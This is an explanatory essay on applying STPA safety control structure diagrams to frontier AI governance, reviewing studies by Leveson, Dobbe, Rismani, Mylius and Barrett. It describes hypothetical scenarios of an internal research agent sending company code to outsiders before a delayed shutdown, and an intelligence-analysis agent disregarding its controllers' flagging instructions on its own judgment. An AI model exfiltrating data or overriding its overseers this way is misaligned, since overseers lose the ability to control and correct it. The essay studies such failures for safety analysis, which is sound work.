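# Control structure diagrams of frontier AI governance

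## How a safety control structure diagram works

A safety control structure diagram shows who constrains whom in a hazardous system and what information the constrainers get back. Safety engineers have drawn them for aircraft brakes, Ontario's water supply and the Deepwater Horizon oil well. Since 2024 a few researchers have drawn them for frontier AI, covering the most capable general-purpose AI models, the companies that train them, and the laws, tests and company policies meant to control both. The diagrams' conventions come from a particular theory of why accidents happen.

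### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) set out that theory under the name STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). One of its examples is an accident at an English chemical plant, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water into the condenser that carried off the heat. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred, the computer should leave everything as it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. It happened to have just added catalyst and had barely begun to increase the cooling water. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere.

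Every component in this accident, including the software, met its specification, so more reliable parts would not have helped. The plant lacked a rule about how its parts interact, namely that water must be flowing whenever catalyst goes in. Leveson calls such a rule a safety constraint, and in STAMP an accident happens when nobody and nothing enforces the constraints the system needs. Safety is therefore a control problem, and an accident investigation should explain why the controls were ineffective.

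Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, each causing the next. Engineers estimate how likely each link is and put barriers between the links. This works well for simple machinery, but the arithmetic usually treats the barriers as independent. If five safety devices each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of being out of action, and their failures are independent, the chance of losing all five at once is one in ten billion. At the Bhopal pesticide plant in 1984, the vent scrubber, flare tower, refrigeration, alarms and water spouts were all useless on the same night. Leveson's chapter in *An STPA Primer* (2013) traces these losses to the shared cause of financial pressure, which had led to cuts in maintenance, staffing and refrigeration, and says an audit two years earlier had noted many of the problems.

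STAMP still accounts for component failures. In its terms, the failure of the O-ring on the space shuttle Challenger mattered because it left the escape of hot gas uncontrolled. One drawback of STAMP is that it doesn't estimate how probable an accident is. Its defenders reply that software and people don't fail in the random way that such an estimate assumes. They also report that, in every comparison, hazard analysis based on STAMP has found everything the older methods found and more. Those reports come from the method's developers, which is a reason for caution.

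### Boxes, arrows and beliefs

The smallest diagram has two boxes and two arrows. The upper box is the controller, which can be any person, body or machine that issues commands, rules or permissions. The lower box is the controlled process, whatever the controller acts on. The downward arrow is a control action, and the upward arrow is feedback, the information the controller receives about what the process is doing. "Control" is used broadly and includes statutes, budgets, certificates and physical interlocks.

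Larger diagrams stack these loops. In an example from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), air traffic control sits above a flight crew, the crew above the aircraft's automation, and the automation above the physical aircraft. The automation is a controlled process for the crew and a controller for the brakes. Height on the page therefore represents authority. Sideways arrows show any information exchanged between controllers at the same level.

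A control action requires authority over the recipient. When a pilot declares an emergency, air traffic control responds, but the declaration is feedback because pilots have no authority over controllers. Leveson's own diagrams show lobbying as feedback to the legislature for the same reason. Confusing control actions with feedback usually does little harm, according to Leveson and Thomas, because a later step of the analysis examines missing and misleading feedback anyway. An arrow shows only that a channel exists by design. The analyst then investigates whether anyone sends, receives or follows the message.

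Each controller has a process model, which consists of its assumptions about the process it controls. A thermostat's process model contains little more than the current and target temperatures, while an air traffic controller's is large and mostly mental. Control theory gives four conditions for controlling a process: a goal, a means of acting on the process, a means of observing it, and a model of it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using algorithmic risk profiles wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. On Dobbe's reading, the system could act on families, but its model left out the harm a false accusation does to a household, so the system could not detect that harm.

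An AI system can go in either box. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a controlled process while people train and monitor it, and as a controller once it makes decisions that act on something else. It is often both at once.

The system boundary separates the system under study from its environment, and the analyst chooses where to draw it. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. For a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material falls inside the boundary and the wind falls outside. This distinction helps separate hazards from losses. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders regard as unacceptable, such as deaths in the town downwind. A hazard is a state of the system, such as the release, that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are at their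 worst.

Where an analyst draws the system boundary can decide what the analysis finds. Dobbe's example is software that predicts crime. An analyst who draws the boundary around the model will look for bias in its outputs. If the boundary also includes the police force, the analyst can see that officers make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol too heavily, and that those arrests become training data for the next version of the model.

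Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a fault. It may show a controller with authority over something it cannot observe, a body that receives detailed reports but has no power to act on them, or two controllers that can give the same process contradictory orders with no way for either to notice.

### From the legislature to the machine

Leveson published a general version of the diagram for regulated American industries in 2004, and it reappears in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). The diagram extends an earlier hierarchy by Jens Rasmussen and Inge Svedung, which covered only operating a system. Leveson's version has two branches side by side, one for developing a system and one for operating it, both with the legislature at the top.

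| Level | What it sends down | What comes back to it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Laws | Government reports, hearings, lobbying, accidents |
| Regulators, industry and user associations, unions, insurers, courts | Regulations, standards, certification, penalties, case law | Certification information, change reports, incident reports, whistleblowers |
| Company management | Safety policy, standards, resources | Status reports, risk assessments, incident and operations reports |
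| Project management (development) or operations management (operation) | Safety standards, or work instructions | Hazard analyses and progress reports, or problem reports and audits |
| Designers and testers (development) or human and automated controllers (operation) | Design constraints and test requirements, or commands to the equipment | Test reports and reviews, or sensor readings |

The physical process is at the bottom of the operations branch. The two branches need links between them. For example, an aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines what it assumed about maintenance and flying conditions when it judged the design safe, and airlines have to report what happens in service. An airline that doesn't know those assumptions can violate them without realizing it.

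Leveson argues that safety requires someone suitable to hold each responsibility in the hierarchy, but that this need not be a government regulator, even though regulators appear in the diagram. In aviation, manufacturers hold most of the responsibilities. She thinks government should step in where companies cannot or will not do the job.

Each of these arrows involves a delay. A command takes time to reach the process, the process takes time to respond, and sensors may report only at intervals. At the top of the hierarchy the delays run to years, because a standard can take that long to write or revise, and the technology may have changed by then. A controller with slow feedback acts on outdated information about the process, so its decisions can be wrong even if they are sensible given that information. This is a particular problem for frontier AI, since a developer can replace a model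 several times while a standards committee finishes one document.

The usual remedy for slow feedback is to delegate decisions to the people closest to the process, who have the freshest information. However, the most responsive controllers are then the ones under the most commercial pressure. Fast feedback can also be less accurate. In Ontario's water system, measuring leftover chlorine gives a quick hint of contamination, while laboratory analysis of samples is slower but more accurate, and the system needs both. Automated test scores and a months-long expert study of an AI model differ in roughly the same way.

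Delays also differ between parts of a system, so some parts change before others. In 1994, two American F-15s shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters had newer, jam-resistant radios that could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones.

### The four steps of STPA, on one release decision

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses a control structure to identify what could go wrong in a system before an accident happens. A related method, CAST, analyses accidents that have already happened. The four steps of STPA are to define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how those actions could occur.

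Suppose a company is preparing to release an AI model. A safety officer can authorise the release, refuse it, or withdraw permission later. An evaluation team gives the model a set of hacking tasks and reports what share it completes. Company policy allows release if the share is below 20 per cent, because management believes the safeguards are adequate for models below that level.

The analyst begins with a loss, in this case serious harm to people outside the company from a cyberattack that the model assisted. The corresponding hazard is that the public has access to a model whose hacking ability exceeds what the safeguards can contain. The analyst should not list an inaccurate test as the hazard, because that is one possible cause and would draw attention away from the others. The analyst then reverses the hazard to get the constraint that the public must not have access to such a model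 and that, if it does, the company must notice and act.

Next comes the drawing.

```
              SAFETY OFFICER
   process model: "this model scores
            below 20 per cent"
        |                      ^
        | authorise,           | test results
        | refuse,              | from the
        | withdraw             | evaluation team
        v                      |
             MODEL RELEASE
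     (the model, its safeguards and
      the engineers who serve it)
```

Then the analyst takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could create the hazard. Leveson and Thomas regard the four as exhaustive. For "authorise", they might come out like this:

| Way of being unsafe | In the release decision |
|---|---|
| Absent when needed | The officer does not authorise a corrected version while a flawed one is still serving the public |
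| Given when it creates a hazard | The officer authorises a model whose hacking ability exceeds what the safeguards can contain |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The officer authorises release before the evaluators have finished |
| Wrong duration | The officer leaves permission standing after engineers connect the model to powerful new tools |

People tend to overlook entries like the top row, because caution feels safe by definition. The bottom row applies only if permission continues over time. If permission is a single act, the same worry appears as a late withdrawal. Each entry names a controller, an action and the actual circumstances that make the action dangerous. The officer's beliefs belong to the last step, where the analyst works out how the unsafe action could happen.

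In one such loss scenario, the evaluators test the model on 1 March, and it completes 12 per cent of the tasks. Over the next four weeks, engineers train it further on programming data and give it a tool for running code. The new version would complete 31 per cent, but nobody has tested it. On 28 March the officer sees 12 per cent in the report, against a limit of 20, and signs.

The officer followed the policy, the test was sound, and the engineers made the improvements they were supposed to make. The decision looks correct to the officer but is unsafe, because the officer's process model described the AI model as it was on 1 March, and the release concerned a different one. Something similar happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had an indication that a valve had moved, but the signal meant only that power had reached it.

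The next step in STPA is to find out why the belief was wrong, because different causes need different remedies. Engineers may have no channel for reporting changes to the officer, or their notice may not arrive until 30 March. The report may state the version number without the officer knowing that it matters. Or the test may be too weak to reveal what the model can do, in which case the 12 per cent was already wrong when it was measured. Only this last fault requires a better test. The others require a rule that permission applies to one exact version and its tools, and lapses when either changes.

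In other scenarios, the decision is correct but has no effect. The officer learns of the problem and withdraws permission. The engineers can switch the model off if the company runs it on its own computers, but if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), copies on other people's machines keep running. The diagram still shows the downward arrow, but nothing it leads to can carry out the order.

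STPA is a worst-case method. It lists an unsafe action even if a safeguard might catch it, and it doesn't rank the actions by likelihood. The length of the list is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the system is.

### The actors in frontier AI, and the diagrams

Frontier AI has actors at most of Leveson's levels. Legislatures pass statutes such as California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, the policies on the risks at which a company will add safeguards or stop (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*). Regulators apply the statutes, and in the European Union the AI Act comes with a Code of Practice on evaluating and reducing systemic risks. Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, examine models. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google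 DeepMind train the models, deployers build products on them, and users give them tasks. When a developer's staff use a model inside the company, the developer is also the deployer. This is called internal deployment and may begin long before any release. The British institute began without the power to stop a release, so a diagram from that time would have shown it providing feedback but having no control action over developers.

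Plenty of published figures show some of these actors with lines between them. The ones examined here meet a narrower test: each belongs to a published structure that has controllers, control actions and feedback, and that covers the development or oversight of AI. An organisation chart fails because it has no feedback, and a list of principles fails because it has no controllers. These pass:

- Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), on the process of developing an AI system.
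- Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, on one AI company whose internal research agent might leak its code.
- Barrett and colleagues, on a single control loop that contains AI.
- Carlucci and colleagues, on a generic developer. They add STECA, which looks for gaps in an early written description of a system, and FRAM, a method from outside STAMP that studies how ordinary variation in work can add up to trouble.
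- A diagram of the political economy of frontier AI as a whole.
- Diagrams of public-sector and hospital AI, among them *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which maps government algorithms with the help of people who have a stake in them. These systems are not frontier AI, but their analysts had more information to draw from.

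## Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024): the development process as a control structure

Roel Dobbe, who studies AI in public institutions at Delft University of Technology, argued for diagrams of this kind two years before he helped draw any. He claims that safety depends on the whole arrangement around a model, including the people who use it and the institutions that set the rules, and that improving the model alone cannot secure it. His example from government is the childcare benefits scandal, which helps explain why he looks beyond the algorithm.

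System Risk Indication (SyRI) was a Dutch legal instrument for building statistical risk profiles of people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In 2020 The Hague District Court ruled the legislation unlawful under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because it gave no information about which facts could justify marking someone as a higher risk. Dobbe recounts that in the childcare benefits cases, many wrongly accused families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. Dobbe finds that several safeguards were missing, including proper legal protection and due process for families that disputed the verdict. With a better classifier, officials would have accused fewer innocent families, but those they did accuse would still have lacked these protections.

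Dobbe acknowledges that the remedy is difficult, because the flexibility of AI systems makes it hard to write down what a controller should believe about them. A control structure also determines who has power over whom, so he wants the people exposed to the harm to have a say in drawing it.

In January 2025, 96 experts published the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI and technical ways to reduce them. A week later, Dobbe (2025) argued in response, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, that the survey confuses safety with reliability. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help a government persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, yet flying is safe because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. He concludes that a claim about a model's safety is meaningless until someone specifies where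 and how people will use the model. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so he calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests simpler, purpose-built systems for many safety-critical jobs.

The reply also covers the European Union's Code of Practice, then in draft. Its drafters had put technical and non-technical measures in separate working groups, a division Dobbe objects to. He expected the product standards under the AI Act to fall short because large companies would like to certify a model once for all uses, and he saw the Code as one place to add measures for particular settings.

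A developer could fairly object that if safety depends on everyone around a model, the analysts will still be at work when the next model arrives. Mylius responds to a similar objection, that STPA is too much work for a company in a hurry. He says analysts can choose one loss and examine only the control actions that bear on it. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is decent evidence about how much work STPA takes. It does less to address the difficulty Dobbe raises, because Google's engineers were studying services whose purpose they knew, and nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model in advance.

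### Three systems, nine diagrams

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) asked whether STPA works on AI without major changes. They chose three systems built on very different kinds of model. The first uses linear regression, in effect a weighted sum of measurements, to estimate a premature baby's risk of sepsis. The second uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from rewards, to set insulin doses. The third uses a generative model that turns text into images, which artists use to sketch storyboards for videos. They chose a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, to represent this kind of model.

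Rismani, Dobbe and Moon drew three diagrams for each system, each centered on a stage where identifiable people or machines make decisions. For the sepsis and storyboard systems, the stages are data preparation, model building and model use. For the insulin system, they are model building, automatic dosing by the algorithm, and the patient's use of the device.

In the sepsis system, which a Dutch team is developing, the controllers at the data stage are the team that collects the data, the team that processes it and the manager of the hospital's database. Together they control the dataset. One unsafe control action would be for the processing team to choose clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The system is meant to warn before any doctor suspects sepsis, so a model trained on such data could score well in testing and be useless on the ward. At the building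 stage, the developers choose the algorithm and the measures of success, and receive test results as feedback.

For the use stage, the analysts had to decide whether to place the software above or below the physician in the diagram. If physicians are free to ignore the software's alarm, the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the same alarm from the same code is a control action, and the software has authority over the physician.

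The insulin system, under development in Canada, works without a human in the loop. The learning algorithm and the pump are controllers, the dose is the control action, and sensor readings supply the feedback. The terms of STPA fit literally, since the algorithm's map of its environment is its process model and its reward model guides the dose. An unsafe control action occurs when the pump fails to release enough insulin at the right moment. The researchers count death, injury, and a patient's loss of comfort and autonomy among the losses.

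The storyboard system has the longest human chain. A responsible AI analyst, an employee who looks after ethical and safety questions, gives requirements for the training data to a product manager, who passes them to the data scientists. Rismani and colleagues found no feedback from the data scientists to the analyst, who can ask for clean data but has no designed way to learn whether the dataset is clean. They suggest an approval step for data quality. Control actions further along the chain include filter thresholds and the prompts that artists type. The top controllers in the paper's control structures are working teams, clinicians and middle managers, roughly the project and operating levels of Leveson's hierarchy.

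### Hazards in the storyboard system

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) had already worked through the same use of image generators in more detail in *Beyond the ML Model*, with slightly different names for the teams. They began with six losses, based on what artists and developers told them they valued: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The table gives their three structures.

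| Stage | Controllers | Control actions analysed | Hazards | Unsafe control actions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | Responsible machine learning team, product team, automated data filters | Set requirements for filtering and for the dataset, design filters, choose thresholds | Poor text-image pairs; harmful content in the data; data that lacks diversity | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | The same two teams, a prompt filter, the image model, an output filter | Choose thresholds, design filters, set the model's parameters and constraints | Image does not match the prompt; no image; unsafe image | 16 |
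| Using the tool | Client, filmmaker, viewer, image tool, finished video | Give requirements, enter prompts, send a message | No video; video the client cannot use; video that spreads false and harmful information | 9 |

One of the 22 entries at the data stage is that the responsible machine learning team delivers its filtering requirements too late, which leads to all three hazards in that row. By then, the product team may have built the dataset and begun training, and would have to start again to fix the data. Everyone involved may have done competent work, and a test of the finished model would reveal the bad images but wouldn't show that the requirements came late.

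In a subtler entry, the filter that removes non-English text may also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use. New vocabulary often comes from marginalised groups, so the tool might be unable to draw what artists from those groups mean. Rismani and colleagues wrote in 2023 that this problem had not been widely discussed for image generators.

When the company combines the model with its filters, the product team tunes the image model, but the other team designs the output filter, whose results the product team never sees. The product team could therefore keep setting the wrong constraints on the model without knowing whether the filter was catching the bad outputs that resulted.

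The researchers also applied an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, to each stage. The analyst goes through a process step by step, identifies how each step could fail, and scores the failures for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The researchers found the problem with new English words using both methods, but found faults in how the teams passed requirements to each other only with STPA, which is modest evidence in its favour. However, the same lead analyst carried out both methods with the same information, and the researchers describe their lists as illustrative, so the counts in the table deserve little weight.

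### Who did the analysis

Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University did most of the work for both papers, and her co-authors commented on drafts. For the 2023 paper, each method took her 10 to 12 hours per stage. The team had already interviewed eight people who build, evaluate or manage image generators and held workshops with 15 artists from six countries. Four of the 2023 authors had some training or industrial practice in the two methods, and none had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

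Rismani had less information on the other two cases. For sepsis, she had a preliminary meeting with the developer and relied mainly on a published paper. For insulin, she met two reinforcement learning researchers every month. She checked the results against existing literature and with experts on each system. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon then turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people with no background in system safety. Four graduate students tried out an early draft.

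So these are mostly one person's diagrams, and there is no measure of how much another analyst's would differ. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst's values shape the result and call for industry standards for what counts as a good analysis. They also warn that a company could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design. The content is hard to check because most of the failures on the list have not happened. The eight interviews and the workshops do support the storyboard case better than a reading of company documents would.

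### Opaque models and uncertain abilities

The researchers chose their cases partly to test whether STPA still works given three features of AI: models whose workings nobody can interpret, abilities that developers can't predict, and outputs that take countless forms. They conclude that it does, with a few adaptations. The main one is to the list of losses. Death, injury and damage are adequate categories for an aircraft, but to identify losses from AI, an analyst also has to consult catalogues of algorithmic harm, industry rules and the people affected.

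A model's opacity limits where an analyst can draw a boundary. Developers choose its architecture and training data, but they don't control, and sometimes don't understand, what it learns. The 2023 paper adds that the inside of an image generator is hard to break into components or draw as a control structure. The analysis therefore treats the model as a single closed box and covers what people and software do around it.

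This is an advantage, because the 2023 team could list dozens of possible faults without knowing which model was involved. It is also a weakness, because the list would be the same whether the model was harmless or dangerous. Anyone who needs to know whether a model's abilities exceed its safeguards still has to test the model. Carlucci and colleagues treat the two kinds of work as complementary, which is a milder position than Dobbe's.

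*From Silos to Systems* deals with uncertain abilities by keeping the diagram up to date. When a model changes, the analyst revises its control actions or its process model, and when a team changes how it evaluates the model, the analyst revises the feedback. This depends on somebody noticing the change. It was also easier for these three systems than it would be for a frontier model, because each has a narrow job. They produce an alarm, a dose and a picture, and the analysts could name the control actions in advance. The image generator has many uses, and it became manageable only when the analysts chose one, a filmmaker preparing a video for a client. None of the three is an agent that uses tools to pursue tasks on its own. The researchers expect their mapping to help with agents by showing where people lack control, but they did not test this.

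### The missing outside bodies

Neither paper names a legislature, regulator, court, standards body, independent auditor, insurer or government testing institute as a controller. Rismani and colleagues say that their boundaries did not explicitly focus on governance inside or outside the company. They propose that standards organisations could adopt the method and that policymakers could then refer to the resulting standards, but neither group appears in any diagram.

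The control structure includes law only indirectly. The responsible AI analyst would normally base the requirements for training data on regulations or company policy, and in the 2023 case lawyers advise the teams on privacy and intellectual property but are not controllers. If a company misread the law or dropped a requirement to save time, nobody in the structure would have the authority to stop it, and people harmed by the product would have no such authority to turn to. This is a problem for the two medical systems, since health regulators are clearly involved in how such products reach patients.

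The control structure also omits senior management. The gap shows in one of the paper's own loss scenarios, in which a responsible AI analyst runs out of time to review a dataset before the product launches. Whoever set the launch date caused the shortage, but no controller in the structure sets launch dates, so the analysis can identify the time pressure but not who should relieve it.

Later studies of frontier developers drew more on the 2024 paper's demonstration of STPA than on its diagrams. Mylius cites the paper for showing how unsafe control actions lead to loss scenarios in narrow systems, then turns to a general-purpose agent inside an AI company. Carlucci and colleagues list it among recent applications of STPA to AI and reach the same conclusion for a frontier developer, that the method needs little adaptation. Both studies used standard STPA rather than PHASE. Both also draw their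 boundary around the company, which includes more of its staff and safeguards but still excludes regulators.

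## Two diagrams of 2025: one AI company and one control loop

Simon Mylius applied STPA to a frontier AI company in early 2025, while a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. He found that no company's safety framework described in detail a structured way to look for hazards. In *STPA & AI Control*, a short talk from that March, Mylius (2025) asks how people who argue that a system is safe can be confident they have covered everything important.

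He borrowed his scenario from Tomek Korbak and colleagues, who had sketched a safety case earlier that year. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the scenario, an AI agent doing research and development inside the company might send sensitive code to outsiders. The sketch belongs to AI control, a field that looks for safeguards that would hold even if a model were working against its owners. Mylius warned that STPA uses the word "control" in a different sense.

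### Inside the company

Mylius draws the system boundary around the company. The boundary encloses staff teams with different duties, the agent, a layer of automated and human checks on the agent's work, and the stores of code and data that the company wants to keep private. Red arrows show control actions and blue arrows show feedback.

The staff and the checking software control the agent, but the agent also issues commands to the computers it works on. Mylius therefore looks for unsafe control actions by the agent as well as by the people and programs above it.

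He starts from six losses and 18 hazards, and prints four of the hazards. He follows one loss, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property, and the hazard that leads to it, the agent transmitting sensitive data to outside parties. This is a loss to the company. If stolen code helped somebody build a dangerous product, people outside the company would suffer too, but the analysis doesn't cover that harm. Carlucci and colleagues, who later built on this work, kept the loss of intellectual property and added the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure.

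Mylius also leaves pre-deployment work out of scope. With his diagram, an analyst can trace a leak to a slow team or a faulty check, but not to a decision about how to train the agent or to the tests that led the company to start using it.

### The shutdown that comes too late

One of the staff teams defends the company against the agent and can shut down the deployment. In Mylius's example, the team detects an attempt to send code outside the company. It lets the agent keep running under closer monitoring to finish some high-priority research, and the attempt succeeds.

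In STPA's terms, this is an unsafe control action of the "too late" kind. Whether a shutdown is too late depends on how long the agent needs to send the code out. A shutdown after an hour protects the code if the agent needs a day, but not if it needs ten minutes. The company therefore has to base its time limit on the agent's speed, not on how quickly its managers can meet.

Mylius gives four causes for the delay:

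- The goal of rapid research conflicts with the security protocol.
- The team wrongly believes that a "controlled risk" approach, in which the agent completes its task under extra monitoring, is enough to prevent the leak.
- Security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist it.
- The people deciding underestimate what a leak would cost compared with a delay to the research.

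He says that loss scenarios like this should lead to safety requirements, and the four causes call for different ones. Engineers could correct the belief about monitoring by checking in advance whether extra monitoring stops an attempt that is already under way. A team that already wants to shut the agent down but isn't allowed to needs a standing right to do so without anyone's consent. Staff can't easily resolve the conflict of goals themselves, since only somebody with authority over both the research and the security staff can decide which goal comes first.

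The missing authority also casts doubt on the diagram, because if research leaders can block a shutdown, they control the deployment, whatever the arrows show. Yet Mylius lists senior leadership among the parties that a broader analysis could include, along with regulators, incident-reporting bodies and compute suppliers. Leadership appears in the scenario as a source of pressure, but the analyst has no loop in which to examine its decisions. Rismani and colleagues' storyboard structure had the same gap, since no controller in it set launch dates.

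Mylius adds that such a delay sets a precedent. Once the company has let a business priority override the security protocol, its staff have reason to expect the same next time.

Other scenarios in his analysis involve software. A bug stops a program's command from taking effect, but the program carries on as if the command had worked because it gets no feedback. This is the same kind of fault as the safety officer's out-of-date test score, except that the mistaken controller is a machine.

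### How strong the evidence is

Mylius compared his results with the safety case that Korbak and colleagues had sketched, and found causes that the sketch did not address. He acknowledges that they never intended the sketch to be exhaustive, so the comparison is weak evidence of how STPA would do against a finished safety case. He also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He claims that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The late shutdown illustrates this fairly well, because every component of the system could be working while the team hesitates.

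He considers several objections to the method. One is that a company may lack people who know STPA, and he replies that someone already working in system safety could learn enough within a few weeks. Another is that the results may be subjective. He answers that there is little data on frontier AI and that numerical methods can fail for events with no precedent, so expert judgement may be the best method available. That is a reasonable defence of judgement, but a reader still doesn't know how different another expert's diagram would be.

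Mylius also answers the possible objection that companies' existing methods are good enough, arguing that the coverage of an unsystematic method is hard to verify. STPA makes coverage easier to check, because a reviewer can take each control action and see whether the analyst considered all four ways it might be unsafe. But the reviewer still depends on the analyst having drawn the right control actions. In the shutdown example, checking every arrow on the diagram would not reveal the missing arrow for the research leaders.

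The analysis also describes a hypothetical company. Mylius thinks a trial on a real system, with information from its developers, would be particularly valuable. He suggests that a company start with one threat and one or two people, who would interview the staff who know the system, draw the control structure, and compare the hazards they find with the company's existing list. He also suggests that the company track the trial's costs as well as its findings.

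### Company frameworks and outside scrutiny

Although the diagram covers only the company, Mylius explains how other governance measures would connect to it. In his account, each supplies something to the STPA and may get something back.

| Measure | What it supplies to the analysis | What the analysis may supply to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Information for controllers' process models | Requirements for tests, where safety relies on limits to the model's abilities |
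| Capability thresholds | Help in identifying unsafe control actions | Places where the company needs a threshold |
| Emergency procedures | Control actions | Situations that need a procedure |
| Ongoing monitoring | Feedback | Gaps in feedback that monitoring could fill |
| External scrutiny | Requests as control actions, responses as feedback | Places where controllers need feedback from outside |

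A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company's framework requires stronger safeguards. It helps the analyst because a control action that is safe below the threshold, such as letting the agent work under existing safeguards, can become unsafe when an upgrade takes the agent past it.

The entry for external scrutiny needs more care, because a control action requires authority over the recipient. An inspector's request for information is a control action if the law obliges the company to answer, but not if the company can decline. An analyst who draws an optional request as a control action will show oversight that doesn't exist. An outside evaluator invited by the company may still provide valuable feedback, but the company can stop inviting them.

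Mylius also describes a way to build a safety case from the analysis. The top claim is that the system is safe to deploy in a certain setting. It rests on claims that the company has prevented each loss, then each hazard behind the loss, then each unsafe control action behind the hazard. Evidence that safeguards deal with each loss scenario supports the lowest claims. When something changes, a reviewer can follow the links upward to find which claims no longer have support. If the company gave the agent new tools, for example, the evidence about how long a leak takes might become outdated, and the claim that the team can shut the agent down in time would lose its support.

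This would suit a company that replaces its models often. Outside readers could also see what the company was relying on, provided it published the case or gave them access. At a minimum, Mylius recommends that developers describe their hazard analysis method in their safety frameworks.

### One loop, with the AI at the bottom

Steve Barrett and four colleagues, working through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, published their paper in December 2025 and later revised it. They wanted to clarify the phrase "loss of control", which some researchers use for a powerful AI suddenly escaping from a laboratory and others for society gradually coming to depend on AI systems until nobody can do without them. They adopted STAMP's view of safety as a control problem, so that someone investigating either kind of loss can ask which part of the control loop stopped working.

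Their diagram is a single loop, with a component on each of the two arrows:

```
                HUMAN CONTROLLER
     (a way of deciding, a process model)
          |                        ^
          v                        |
      ACTUATOR                  SENSOR
   (carries out the         (brings back
       decision)             information)
          |                        ^
          v                        |
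               CONTROLLED PROCESS
            (a system that includes AI)
```

The controller might be the staff of a company that runs an AI service. The actuator is whatever puts their decisions into effect, such as a change to the model's standing instructions, a replacement model, new safeguards on the interface or an emergency shutdown. The sensor reports on the behaviour of the AI or the system around it. Separating these parts helps an analyst tell whether the controller never gave an order or gave one that had no effect.

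Barrett and colleagues ask how AI could make each part of the loop go wrong. Their answers form a table of prompts with just over 20 rows, nearly all about systems already in operation. Each row connects a control action, how it could become unsafe, the cause, and usually the characteristic of AI behind that cause. A practitioner analysing a hospital's AI system, for example, would look for similar loops and use the rows as reminders.

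One of the scenarios, classed under the controller's decision-making, is about dependence. The staff recognise that they ought to take a system offline but are unwilling to, and the unsafe control action is their failure to order the shutdown. They may need the revenue, the system may keep an essential service running, or powerful investors may object. The reason can also be psychological, as people who have staked their reputations on a project find it hard to admit that it has a problem.

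In another scenario, the controller acts, but the action doesn't last long enough. A company or government introduces a safeguard, no accident follows, and the people in charge decide they never needed it and remove it. But the safeguard may have been preventing accidents, or they may have been lucky. A company or government may also remove a safeguard because new leaders want faster growth or a competitor has weaker rules.

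The table can be read in either direction. A practitioner responsible for one system starts with the hazard and works back to its causes, which keeps the analysis manageable. Policymakers can start with a characteristic of AI, such as its rapid development, and see which failures it contributes to. Because the table is general, the hazard in every row is that the system doesn't meet "safety constraint X", and the practitioner has to supply X. The table therefore gives little help to someone who doesn't already know what the system must never do.

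### The bomb-threat example

To try out the prompts, Barrett and colleagues invented a national intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read the messages of suspected terrorists. The agent flags conversations that seem to involve planning a bombing, and human intelligence officers act on the flags. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bombing threat. The controllers are the people overseeing the agent, who sample both flagged and unflagged conversations, compare the results with information from other sources, and adjust the agent's instructions.

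In one scenario, the controllers tell the agent to flag every conversation that contains a certain word. The agent learns that this would send the officers too many false alarms, so it doesn't comply. The controllers notice the missing flags and order the agent to obey, which makes the system more dangerous because the officers now have too many conversations to screen. Every part of the loop is active and the feedback about the missing flags is accurate, but the controllers don't know why the flags are missing.

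This does not show that the agent should have the last word. The same analysis includes an agent whose trainers taught it to value privacy, and which withholds flags that would identify the people talking. The controllers would see missing flags in both cases and need a way to find out why, which the example doesn't provide.

Barrett and colleagues report that the prompts were straightforward to apply and that many rows fitted the case. Since they wrote the prompts and invented the case, this shows little about how easily other people could use the prompts. Their worked example is also imprecise in places. One of its unsafe control actions is that the human controller believes the agent is safe and puts it back into use. This combines the action with its cause, which STPA is meant to identify separately in its last step.

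### The cases Barrett and colleagues leave out

The loop has one human controller and one process, and the paper acknowledges how much this excludes. It doesn't fully address systems with several AI agents, systems that improve themselves or modify their own training, or systems with no single controller. It leaves out AI that acts as the controller, people who use AI to help them control something else, and malicious people inside or outside the system. It also concentrates on operation and doesn't cover design and development in detail.

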